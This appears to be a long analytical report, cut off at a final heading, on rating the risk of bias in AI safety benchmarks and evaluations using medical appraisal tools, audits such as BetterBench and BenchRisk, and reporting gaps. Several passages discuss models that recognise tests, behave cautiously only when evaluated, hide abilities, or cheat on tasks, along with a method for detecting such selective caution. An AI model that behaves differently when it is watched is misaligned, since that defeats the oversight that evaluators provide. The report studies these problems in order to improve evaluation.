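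When a model can tell that it is being tested, the evaluation has a problem similar to that of a trial in which patients know which treatment they are getting and change their behaviour as a result. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2026 assessment that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get a reassuring score, however carefully the evaluators measure its behaviour.

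In the selective reporting domain, RoB 2 reviewers check whether researchers followed an analysis plan finalised before they saw the outcome data. Few AI evaluators register such a plan, so coders will often have to answer "no information". They also can't detect a test whose results nobody published.

Sampling uncertainty and conflict of interest should stay out of the bias rating. Moons and colleagues separate bias from imprecision, which comes from a small sample and wouldn't consistently push results in one direction. Sterne and colleagues left funding out of RoB 2 because it acts through the other domains. For example, a sponsor can influence which result gets published, so rating funding separately would count the same problem twice. Under a separate Cochrane standard, reviewers consider how conflicts of interest might have affected a trial's design and results.

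That reasoning works less well for AI, because so many of the other answers will be "no information". Only three of the 20 reports in *Audit Cards* gave any information on how evaluators are selected and paid. A map should therefore list who ran each test next to its bias rating, so readers can decide how far to trust the evaluator where information is missing.

### An appraisal of BBQ

BBQ, the social-bias benchmark in Prandi and colleagues' study, consists of short stories about two people, each followed by a question with three possible answers. In one story, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi by phone, and the model must choose which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. Another version adds a sentence that makes the answer clear.

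Alicia Parrish and colleagues, mostly at New York University, released BBQ in 2021. OpenAI reported scores on it in the o1 system card of December 2024. Although o1 is now old, its system card is a convenient example because Staufer and colleagues assessed the card's reporting. The ratings below are judgements, and another coder might rate several items differently.

| Domain | BBQ as an instrument, today | OpenAI's BBQ scores for o1 |
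|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Some concerns: the stereotypes are documented, but a quiz may not predict behaviour elsewhere | Some concerns, for the same reason |
| Contamination | High: the questions and answers are public | Unclear: o1 came out three years after BBQ |
| Elicitation | Some concerns: the "can't tell" option makes bias easy to avoid | Unclear: minimal detail on methods and access |
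| Automated judge | Low: every question has a fixed answer | Low |
| Test recognition | High: the stories follow an obvious pattern | High, for the same reason |
| Sampling uncertainty | Some concerns: many questions come from few templates | Some concerns: no margin of error |
| Selective reporting | Some concerns: users can choose among many scores | Some concerns: only overall figures |
| Conflict of interest | Low: academic authors | High: OpenAI tested its own product |

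The two columns differ most on conflict of interest, so a map that rated only the benchmark would miss a serious reason for caution about the score. An instrument's rating also needs a date, because the risk of contamination can change over time. BBQ would have rated well on contamination in 2021, when no existing model could have trained on it, but it has since become less trustworthy even though the benchmark itself hasn't changed.

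The scores themselves show why selective reporting matters. OpenAI reported that o1 answered 96 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly. When it did name one of the two people, it avoided the stereotyped choice only 5 per cent of the time. Parrish and colleagues combine these two kinds of information into a bias score for ambiguous questions:

bias = (1 − *A*) × (2*S* − 1)

*A* is the share of correct answers, and *S* is the share of stereotyped choices among the answers that name a person. For o1 this gives 0.04 × (2 × 0.95 − 1), or 3.6 per cent, on a scale from −100 to 100. o1 made a stereotyped choice on about 3.8 per cent of ambiguous questions and the opposite choice on about 0.2 per cent. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it published both the 96 per cent and the 5 per cent, because the first figure alone would have suggested to readers that the errors were harmless guesses, and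 the second alone that the model stereotyped people constantly.

BBQ's size also makes its scores look more precise than they are. Half of its 58,492 questions are ambiguous. If those 29,246 questions were unrelated, a score of 96 per cent on them would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points. But the questions come from about 325 templates with the names and groups changed. If a model got either all or none of each template's questions right, the margin would be about 2 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two.

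If a test's overall rating is that of its worst bias domain, both BBQ and the o1 scores are at high risk. Most AI evaluations would probably get the same rating, since almost all have a serious weakness in at least one domain. In medicine, Moons and colleagues say, reviews have already rated most studies of AI prediction models at high risk. If every bubble on a map is red, the map doesn't help a funder choose between tests. A better map would keep the overall rating but let users filter by domain, so that someone worried about contamination can find the tests with private questions.

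The map also needs a rating for missing information. Sterne and colleagues removed the "unclear" judgement from RoB 2, partly because reviewers had used it so often. PROBAST+AI still has one. *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, a 2026 review that used QUADAS-3, rated a study "insufficient" if information was missing and no domain was at high risk. A rating like this suits AI safety evaluations because companies leave so much out of system cards, and a regulator can ask for the missing details. An unclear rating should never count as low risk, because companies would then benefit from disclosing less.

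### Whether raters agree

These ratings are more trustworthy when different people reach the same ones, and often they don't. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two outside reviewers reassessed 109 physical therapy trials that Cochrane reviewers had already rated with the older tool. The two groups' agreement on the overall rating was 0.02 on a version of kappa, almost exactly what chance would produce.

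In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four people apply the tool to a random sample of trials. Agreement between raters was only 0.16, even though RoB 2's more structured questions were supposed to improve it. Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues drew on 139 reviews in *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* and also found low agreement between raters using PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI.

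The original QUADAS seems to do much better. In *Evaluation of QUADAS, a tool for the quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy* (Whiting, Weswood and colleagues, 2006), three reviewers rated 30 studies, and each matched the final consensus on 85 to 91 per cent of the answers. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, and if the reviewers helped to reach the consensus, they would agree with it more often than with each other. *Piloting QUADAS-3* (Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports generally positive feedback from users, but that doesn't show that they agree when they use the tool.

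Training on the specific subject helps. For *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues spent about 40 hours practising and writing detailed instructions for one review. With these instructions, agreement was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the next 11. The average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. At those speeds, one person would need about 404 hours to appraise all 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts without instructions, and about 98 hours with them, plus the 40 hours of preparation. But the improvement comes from only 16 trials, and 0.42 is far below the 0.80 in the model protocol for screening.

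Agreement between coders also depends on the question. In the physical therapy study, it was 0.62 on whether researchers had generated a random sequence, but −0.04 on "other bias". A tool for AI should therefore rely on facts that coders can look up, such as whether a benchmark's answers are public. Construct validity will always need more judgement, so a map should publish both coders' answers and reasons for that domain. Readers learn more from seeing why two experts disagree than from seeing only a compromise.

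Low agreement between raters is a strong reason not to exclude tests because of their ratings, but a weaker reason not to rate them at all. Leaving tests unrated means giving them all the same weight, which is usually a worse judgement than the ratings would be.

### Whether quality depends on use

A dataset's usefulness depends on its purpose, which is why Röttger and colleagues decided not to rate datasets. But some flaws matter for every purpose. If a model has memorised a test's answers, for example, its score is misleading whether a researcher, company or regulator uses it.

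PROBAST+AI and QUADAS-3 deal with this by assessing applicability separately from bias. Moons and colleagues have users first state the intended purpose, then judge whether the participants, the information about them and the outcome match it. A well-conducted study can therefore still be unsuitable for a particular reader.

For example, BBQ is directly applicable for a researcher who wants to know whether a model relies on stereotypes when a story is ambiguous. It is much less relevant to an employer who wants to use the model to rank job applicants, since it contains no such task. It is even less relevant to a hospital in India, because its stereotypes mostly come from the United States. The map-makers can't anticipate every use, but they can rate bias once, state which use they had in mind when rating applicability, and record the language, country and task so that others can judge whether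 the test applies to their own use.

### Rating a claim with GRADE

Risk-of-bias tools rate one study or result at a time. Reviewers in medicine usually use GRADE to rate how certain a conclusion is based on all the evidence, and they use RoB 2 ratings as one input. Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, imprecise results, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (evidence about different people or conditions from those in the question) and publication bias.

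Most AI tests are neither randomised trials nor observational studies of patients, so a team using GRADE has to choose a starting level of certainty. A direct test of a model can reasonably start at high, as well-designed studies of diagnostic tests do. GRADE's five reasons for lowering the rating still apply.

Reviewers can't use GRADE to rate the claim "this agent does not cheat", because no number of tests could show that an agent never cheats. The claim needs a limit and a setting, such as "this agent cheats on fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary office tasks". Suppose the only evidence is three tests in which the agent's developer gave it 1,000 tasks in total and saw no cheating.

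| Reason for lowering certainty | Invented evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | In many runs, the agent wrote that it might be in a test | Down one level |
| Imprecision | The true rate could be three in 1,000 | Down one level |
| Inconsistency | All three tests had the same result | None |
| Indirectness | The agent worked in a mock office | Down one level |
| Publication bias | The developer doesn't register its tests | Suspected, but the rating is already at the bottom |

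The rating for imprecision uses the same formula as the chance of missing a rare type of benchmark. If an agent never cheats in *n* unrelated tasks, the upper limit on its true rate of cheating, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n*, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 tasks. To support a limit of 0.1 per cent, the developer would need about 3,000 unrelated tasks with no cheating. Running the same 30 tasks a hundred times would not be enough.

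Certainty is therefore very low. The tests are poor grounds for believing that the agent hardly ever cheats, though this doesn't mean that it probably does. More tasks would fix the imprecision but not the problems caused by the mock office or the agent's suspicion that it is being tested, so a developer could spend a lot of money on extra runs and raise the rating by only one level.

Claims about ability are even harder to assess. If a model fails to find a security flaw in 3,000 attempts, the formula gives an upper limit on its success rate with the same prompts and tools. An attacker can use better ones, which the 3,000 attempts didn't test. Reviewers can treat this as indirectness under GRADE, but they would have to guess how much difference better prompts and tools might make.

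Showing that a model can do something takes much less evidence than showing that it can't. One well-documented run in which the model finds a new flaw without help is enough to show that it can. Weak elicitation casts doubt only on the claim that a model can't do something, because it can hide an ability but can't create one. Reviewers should rate the two claims separately, even when they rely on the same tests.

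There is some evidence that people can apply GRADE consistently. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 review of reviews, three pairs of reviewers had an average kappa of 0.75 (range 0.5 to 1). But the same reviewer was in all three pairs, and they were rating evidence in a field with established methods. Reviewers of AI tests would first have to agree on what counts as indirect evidence, which is likely to be the hardest part because almost every test takes place in an artificial setting.

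## What have quality audits of AI benchmarks found?

Several teams have audited AI benchmarks using their own checklists. They agree that most benchmarks have serious weaknesses, but agree much less on which ones are good. They have rated only a small share of the safety tests in the inventories.

### Three general audits

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) rated 24 benchmarks against a list of good practices. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 benchmarks on BenchRisk, a scale of how well a benchmark guards against misleading its users. The counts of safety benchmarks below include tests of bias, truthfulness and ethics.

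| | Reuel, Hardy and colleagues | Bean and colleagues | McGregor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 24 benchmarks, mostly well known | 445 papers from six conferences | 26 benchmarks, mostly well known |
| Safety benchmarks | 7, including one for self-driving cars | About 36, classed as "alignment" | 13 |
| Criteria | 46 good practices | 21 questions about what the benchmark measures and how | 57 ways to fail and 196 remedies |
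| Raters | At least two per benchmark | 29 experts, usually one per paper | Two per benchmark |
| Agreement (types of kappa) | Not reported | 0.52, on 46 papers | 0.53, on one benchmark |

The BetterBench and BenchRisk audits together rate only 13 language-model safety benchmarks, because all six that BetterBench rates are also in BenchRisk. By contrast, each of the large inventories lists at least 140 tests.

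The BetterBench criteria came from earlier research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. Raters scored each criterion 0, 5, 10 or 15, and an average of 10 counted as reasonably good. The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes whether the code works. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce the published results, and 14 included neither repeated tests on the same model nor any estimate of statistical uncertainty. MMLU scored lowest, at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Companies were reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

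Those results describe the benchmarks of 2024. The project continues as BetterBench, an online database with star ratings and a "safety" tag, where users can suggest more benchmarks.

A good BetterBench score mainly shows that a benchmark's makers documented and packaged it well. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues gave every criterion the same weight, so explanatory comments in the code count as much towards the usability score as reporting statistical uncertainty. Cochrane objects to quality scales for the same reason. BetterBench also doesn't assess whether a benchmark measures what it claims to, because judging that would take experts in each subject.

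Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on AI benchmarks. They narrowed 46,114 conference papers to 2,189 with a keyword search and then to 522 with a language model, and experts selected the final 445. Of these, 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

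Only 23 of the 445 benchmarks, about 5 per cent, compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, according to the detailed counts in the paper's appendix. Reviewers judged 119 benchmarks to be realistic in themselves. According to the paper, however, 31 per cent of the benchmarks included a comparison with a more realistic setting. For a safety test, that comparison would help to show whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in the test also refuses it in ordinary use. The percentages cover all 445 benchmarks, so the figures for safety tests alone may be higher or lower.

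BenchRisk works more like an engineer's risk assessment. Each way a benchmark could mislead people has a severity between 0 and 1, and raters set its likelihood at 1 unless the benchmark's makers have done something to prevent it. For example, the severity is 0.8 if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, because they can keep adjusting a model until it scores well. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, restricts this, which reduces the likelihood to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3), so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points in each of five dimensions and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

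The benchmarks did worst on longevity, which is how well their scores stay meaningful over time. AILuminate scored 75 and a private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, but none of the other 24 scored more than 28. The six that scored zero are all safety benchmarks, including BBQ, TruthfulQA and MACHIAVELLI. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores to academic researchers' incentives to publish their data, which makes results reproducible but also lets developers train on the questions.

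AILuminate also had the best overall average, 74, while the next safety benchmarks, ToxiGen and BBQ, scored 49. Some of the researchers behind BenchRisk helped create AILuminate, and the list of failures began with problems they had found while building it and its predecessor. They acknowledge that this probably favours the benchmarks they looked at first. AILuminate may well deserve its lead, since its makers keep the scoring program private, but the result would be more convincing if outsiders had done the rating.

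### The same name for different measurements

Even a well-made benchmark can mislead people who compare its scores with another benchmark's. In the AISafetyBenchExplorer catalogue, Solanke found that the terms "refusal rate", "attack success rate" and "safety score" are used with different judges, units and definitions of success.

Two of Solanke's examples are NESSiE and CASTLE. NESSiE's Safe Score is the share of cases in which a model withholds information it should keep secret, as judged by an automated keyword check. CASTLE's Safety Score measures whether answers are safe for the particular student who asked, and weights several components equally. A score of 80 on NESSiE means the model leaked the secret in a fifth of cases, but an 80 on CASTLE could mean it did fairly well on every component or very badly on one. With four components, scores of 80, 80, 80 and 80 would have the same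 average as 100, 100, 100 and 20.

The same refusal rate can be the best possible result on one benchmark and the worst on another. A model that refused every request would score 100 per cent on both the refusal rate of the Chinese SafetyPrompts dataset, where the requests are harmful, and the over-refusal rate of OR-Bench, where they are harmless.

These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Solanke acknowledges that nobody has run a program over the whole catalogue to count how often benchmarks use one name for different metrics. A map of AI tests can avoid the confusion if coders record who or what judges the answers, what counts as one case and what counts as success, instead of just copying the metric's name.

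### Different names for the same measurement

Benchmarks with different names can also measure much the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for this overlap in eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions, using answers from 192 models. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Item response theory comes from the design of exams and psychological tests. Instead of just counting correct answers, it estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

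*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates people. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent when *a* is 1 and 95 per cent when *a* is 3, so the second question reveals more about who is better. In this study the test-takers are AI models, and the "correct" answer is whatever the benchmark rewards, which is often a refusal.

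Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then checked which abilities were correlated across the 134 models with complete scores. A single "safety" ability explained only 47 per cent of the differences between models, while three abilities explained 77 per cent. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also treats safety benchmarks as covering various harms rather than one underlying skill.

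| Ability | Benchmarks | What scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A classifier or a program that compares texts |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that the names of the abilities are only labels for the pattern. Do-Not-Answer, for example, consists of requests that a model should refuse, yet it is grouped with TruthfulQA. The three groups match three kinds of scoring, shown in the last column, so some of the difference between them may come from the scoring method and not the models' behaviour. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would be a good way to test this.

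HarmBench and SORRY-Bench overlap the most, with a correlation of 0.89. Results on one therefore account for about 79 per cent (0.89 squared) of the variation in results on the other. If both are in one cell of a map, the cell shows two tests but gives little more information about how models compare than either test alone. Someone with money for one new test would probably learn more from a different kind of test than from a third like these.

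I would be wrong to merge them, though.

A map should still list both tests when their results are similar across many models, because they can cover different dangers, and a new model may have a weakness that only one of them detects. A second test is also useful if the answers to the first have leaked into training data. The map-makers could draw a link between the two bubbles.

Overlap is a bigger problem when people average the scores. Suppose a developer makes a model refuse more often, which raises its scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB by ten points each and lowers its score on OR-Bench-Hard by ten. The average of the four rises by five points, even though the model may only have become more reluctant to answer anything.

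The number of questions is also a poor guide to the amount of evidence. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten questions chosen to suit each model ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark did. This is another reason not to measure coverage by counting questions, which is how Prandi and colleagues measured it.

The same method can help detect models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every question and sometimes only on certain ones. A check for unlikely answer patterns caught at least 90 per cent of the models that were cautious selectively, but only 35 per cent of those that were cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94 per cent for both. The pattern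 check also flags one in ten honest models, and nobody has shown that it works on a model trained to evade it.

### An audit of ten models

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) audits the public evidence on ten models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and six whose weights anyone can download. It treats capability, behavioural safety and governance separately. Behavioural safety covers privacy, flattery of users and resistance to attacks, while governance covers how open the developer is and whether outsiders can check its work.

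Capability scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores for resisting an attacker with 100 attempts ranged from 0.15 to 0.52. Only two of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, had publicly reported results for 100 attempts. The other eight resistance scores are estimates, including the highest, Llama 4's, so the wider range may not mean that models differ more in safety than in ability.

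The number of estimated scores in the whole table is also unclear. Ulurmak and Kurban mark 13 of the 70 scores as estimates, but their separate list of sources labels 27 as estimates. They say the labels serve different purposes, but 27 seems the safer figure for judging how much direct evidence exists.

The missing results matter because nobody can work them out from single-attempt tests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.95 against one attempt and 0.37 against 100. If these are the model's success rates and each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding against it, the second score would be below 0.01. Evidently, either the attempts aren't independent or the two tests differ in other ways.

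Scoring governance separately from behaviour changes the comparison between companies' closed models and downloadable ones. The closed models lead by an average of about 0.11 for behavioural safety and 0.27 for governance, so a combined score would make their behaviour look better than the evidence suggests. Ulurmak and Kurban decline to rank the models because the tests used different methods and too many results were missing. That seems right, and a map with models in its columns should mark cells with missing results as incomplete instead of filling them with estimates.

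### How far the audits agree

The audits agree most closely that statistical uncertainty often goes unreported. It was missing from 14 of BetterBench's 24 benchmarks and from 84 per cent of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, and the criticisms that Eriksson and colleagues reviewed also include this problem. The BenchRisk results are more favourable. Consistency, which includes having enough questions for a stable score, was one of its higher-scoring dimensions, averaging 54, compared with 12 for longevity.

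The audits aren't independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence. McGregor and colleagues took 19 of their remedies from BetterBench, and Anka Reuel is an author of both papers.

The audits often disagree on individual benchmarks. GPQA scores twice as high as MMLU in BetterBench, but only slightly higher in BenchRisk (43 against 40). McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two sets of scores and suggest that they may be independent. However, the audits share only 14 benchmarks, and with so few, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

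Some disagreement between audits is deliberate. BetterBench gives benchmarks higher ratings for making their questions public, which helps other researchers, while BenchRisk gives them higher ratings for keeping questions private, which helps people who rely on the scores. Using either set of ratings in an evidence gap map therefore means prioritizing one group's needs over the other's.

### Fading out weak tests

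A map can show low-rated tests as faint bubbles instead of giving every test the same weight. The example below uses BenchRisk scores for six tests:

- **Toxic language:** ToxiGen (49), the toxicity part of DecodingTrust (40) and RealToxicityPrompts (25)
- **Social bias:** BBQ (49) and BOLD (26)
- **Privacy:** the privacy part of DecodingTrust (28)

The table shows how many tests stay solid if the map fades those below 35, a cut-off chosen only for illustration.

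| Risk | All tests | Average of the five dimensions | Correctness only | Lowest of the five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Social bias | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rating the tests by their average score makes privacy look like the obvious gap. Rating them by correctness alone makes the three risks look equally well covered. Rating them by their lowest-scoring dimension makes every test look weak and puts BOLD (8) above BBQ (0), although BBQ has a much higher average.

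Small differences between raters could also change the results. The toxicity part of DecodingTrust scores 34 for correctness, one point below the cut-off, and five people who rated BBQ separately were unanimous on only 117 of the 196 remedies. A map should therefore let users choose the dimension and the cut-off, and show the full count next to the faded one.

An evidence gap map should still show tests that score poorly for longevity, because improving one may be cheaper than building a new one. The privacy test scores 38 for correctness but zero for longevity, and McGregor and colleagues say that keeping more of a benchmark confidential would substantially improve its longevity. If the map left this test out, a funder who saw the empty cell might pay for a new one, when new confidential questions for the existing test could be enough.

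## Are easily measured harms over-represented?

A quality rating can only cover published tests. Suppose a company wonders whether its chatbot makes users lonelier. It might run a trial, find that the chatbot does, and publish nothing. It might measure both loneliness and satisfaction, then publish only the satisfaction scores. Or it might never run the trial, because a good one would take a year and experts disagree about how to measure loneliness. An evidence gap map would have the same empty cell for loneliness in all three cases.

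Withholding a trial's results and choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results are both forms of reporting bias, in which what gets published depends on what researchers found. The trial that was never run is an example of measurability bias, in which harms that are easier to test for get more tests, regardless of their importance. Disclosure rules can reduce reporting bias but not measurability bias, because a company has no results to disclose from a test that was never run.

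### How medicine finds missing results

Medical researchers normally enter a trial in a public registry before recruiting patients, and state which outcomes they will measure. Reviewers can look for registered trials that ended years ago without published results. They can also compare the outcomes in a paper with those in the registry to see whether the researchers switched to more flattering ones.

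People who evaluate AI have many opportunities to switch measures after seeing the results. If an unsafe model had a 20 per cent chance of passing a safety test under each of five reasonable scoring methods, and the results were independent, it would pass at least one 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Real scoring methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an evaluator who chose the method afterwards would still pass too many unsafe models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can also vary the model, the prompts and the sampling settings until they get the result they want, sometimes without realising it.

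Reviewers without a registry can look for missing trials with a funnel plot. Each dot is a trial, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Small trials are less precise and scatter more widely, so the dots should form an upside-down funnel. If researchers have left small trials with disappointing results unpublished, one of the bottom corners will be empty. The method needs about ten trials to be worth using, and a lopsided funnel can have other causes, such as small trials enrolling sicker patients.

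A funnel plot works only if every dot estimates the same quantity, and AI evaluations seldom do. One benchmark might find that 12 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, another that 40 per cent of jailbreaks succeed, and a trial that a chatbot helps 20 per cent more amateurs finish a procedure. These results can't be plotted on the same axis as they are, and even if they were converted to a standard unit, the dots would still be far apart for reasons unrelated to missing results.

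Several teams running the same test on the same model would solve this, but they rarely do. In Reuel, Chim and colleagues' catalogue of published results, 98.2 per cent of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party, so most funnel plots would have a single dot. Human-uplift trials are the most likely exception. If ten teams used the same stand-in procedure to compare a chatbot with a search engine, reviewers could plot the ten differences.

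ROB-ME ("risk of bias due to missing evidence") is a more promising tool for AI because it starts from known studies instead of a pattern of dots. Reviewers list the eligible studies in a table and mark which ones have a result for each outcome. For each missing result, they ask whether the researchers measured the outcome and probably left the result out because of what it showed. They also consider whether entire studies are missing, then judge how much the gaps could have distorted the combined result.

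A map of AI evaluations has no combined result to judge, but its makers could still use the table, with model releases in the rows and hazards in the columns. For each hazard, coders would mark whether the developer published a result, mentioned a test without giving the result, or didn't mention the hazard. A regulator can follow up on tests mentioned without results. For example, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta claimed to have tested Llama 3.1 for help with weapons of mass destruction, but offered only a vague statement that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift".

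### What developers leave out

The most detailed study of what developers omit is about social impacts. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 sets of documents that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. For each of seven impacts, they gave a report 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for enough detail to understand the method.

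The third-party column below counts one source's result for one model, so a paper that tests 20 models can add 20.

| Social impact | Developers' release reports that mention it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
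| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64. Those averages exaggerate how much more carefully third parties report, because a developer gets a 0 for every impact it leaves out, while third parties are scored only on the impacts they chose to study. The 186 release reports alone average about 0.56, or about 1.7 if we count only the impacts they mention. So roughly half of the gap arises because developers omit impacts, and the rest because they give less detail on the ones they report.

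Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues accepted third-party papers only if they were peer-reviewed, though they also included leaderboards. This rule leaves out preprints and probably raises the third-party average, because reviewers tend to ask for details of methods. The search terms may also have affected the counts, since the team used five terms for sensitive content, including the very broad "harm", but only "moderation" and "labor" for working conditions.

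The scores measure how much a report explains, not how good the evaluation was. They also don't cover weapons or loss of control, because the study left out joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which mostly deal with subjects outside its seven impacts. Within the study's scope, the scoring looks reliable, since pairs of annotators separately scored 390 items and gave identical scores to 85 per cent of them.

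### Hard to measure or unwelcome to publish

To find out why developers leave things out, the team interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. Their answers mix two explanations, that some harms are hard to measure and that some results are unwelcome. A funder needs to distinguish them because research money could help with measurement, but if the results are unwelcome, a better test may just give companies another result to withhold.

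Environmental costs are the clearest case of unwelcome results. When the team's quarterly figures are averaged by year, developers' scores for reporting these costs fall from about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.2 for those released in 2025. Companies must still know how to estimate the electricity that training uses. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies don't report on it because they don't want to look bad. New developers that never reported such costs could account for part of the fall, but the team also found that individual companies gave less detail over time. Emissions can also be hard to estimate. Another interviewee said that some computing suppliers won't reveal where their data centres are, and the location affects the emissions from a given amount of electricity.

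One interviewee said that bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it, and another said that their company plays the subject down because of the political climate. Outsiders have produced 465 results on bias, so the difficulty of testing can't fully explain why two-thirds of release reports don't mention it. Difficulty may still explain why so many bias tests are simple, such as checking which jobs a model associates with women.

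Working conditions are different because outsiders lack the information. A company can look up how many people label its data and what it pays them, but a university can't find out unless the company or its contractors cooperate. Measuring the psychological effects of moderating violent content would be harder, though researchers have studied moderators at other kinds of companies. The zero in the third-party column is therefore weak evidence that working conditions are hard to measure.

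Sensitive content has the most tests, and it is both easy to measure and commercially important. One interviewee said it is easier to define than the other impacts, and another said companies focus on toxic output because it could damage their reputation. Either reason could explain the 1,388 results.

If developers used to publish a figure, or outsiders publish it now, difficulty alone doesn't explain why a company doesn't publish it. The ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, aren't enough to establish how common each motive is. But one interviewee's account of when evaluations happen is plausible for any business: they have to "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

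### What companies choose to put in system cards

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found that developers' choice of safety tests for new models was "highly idiosyncratic" and drew on only a small fraction of the open datasets available.

Companies also do most of the testing themselves. The 2026 mapping *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them, and found that 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in many companies' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. An internal test may be sound, but the company controls both the test and the decision to publish it, so a map that counts published evaluations can't show how many others the company ran.

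The small number of outside evaluators can also skew which harms get tested. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), only a few developers take part in outside assessment, all voluntarily, and evaluators such as Apollo Research and SecureBio often concentrate on particular risks. If no outside organisation specialises in a hazard, it may not be tested externally, even if it is easy to test and no company objects.

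Companies can also choose whether to report a model's behaviour before or after they add safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could get from the model by disabling its protections or stealing it, while testing with them shows whether the model refuses dangerous requests in normal use. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should publish both results, and illustrate why with four models that are now old.

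| Model | Correct answers about dangerous chemistry | Dangerous chemistry requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o when only knowledge is measured, and as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro when only refusals are measured. But o1 scores much higher on knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge with questions mild enough for the public versions to answer. This is a reasonable substitute here, but it may underestimate what the models could do without safeguards.

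A map should record whether each result was measured before or after safeguards were applied. Otherwise, a company could publish only the result that looks better, and the hazard would still count as covered.

### A test for measurability bias

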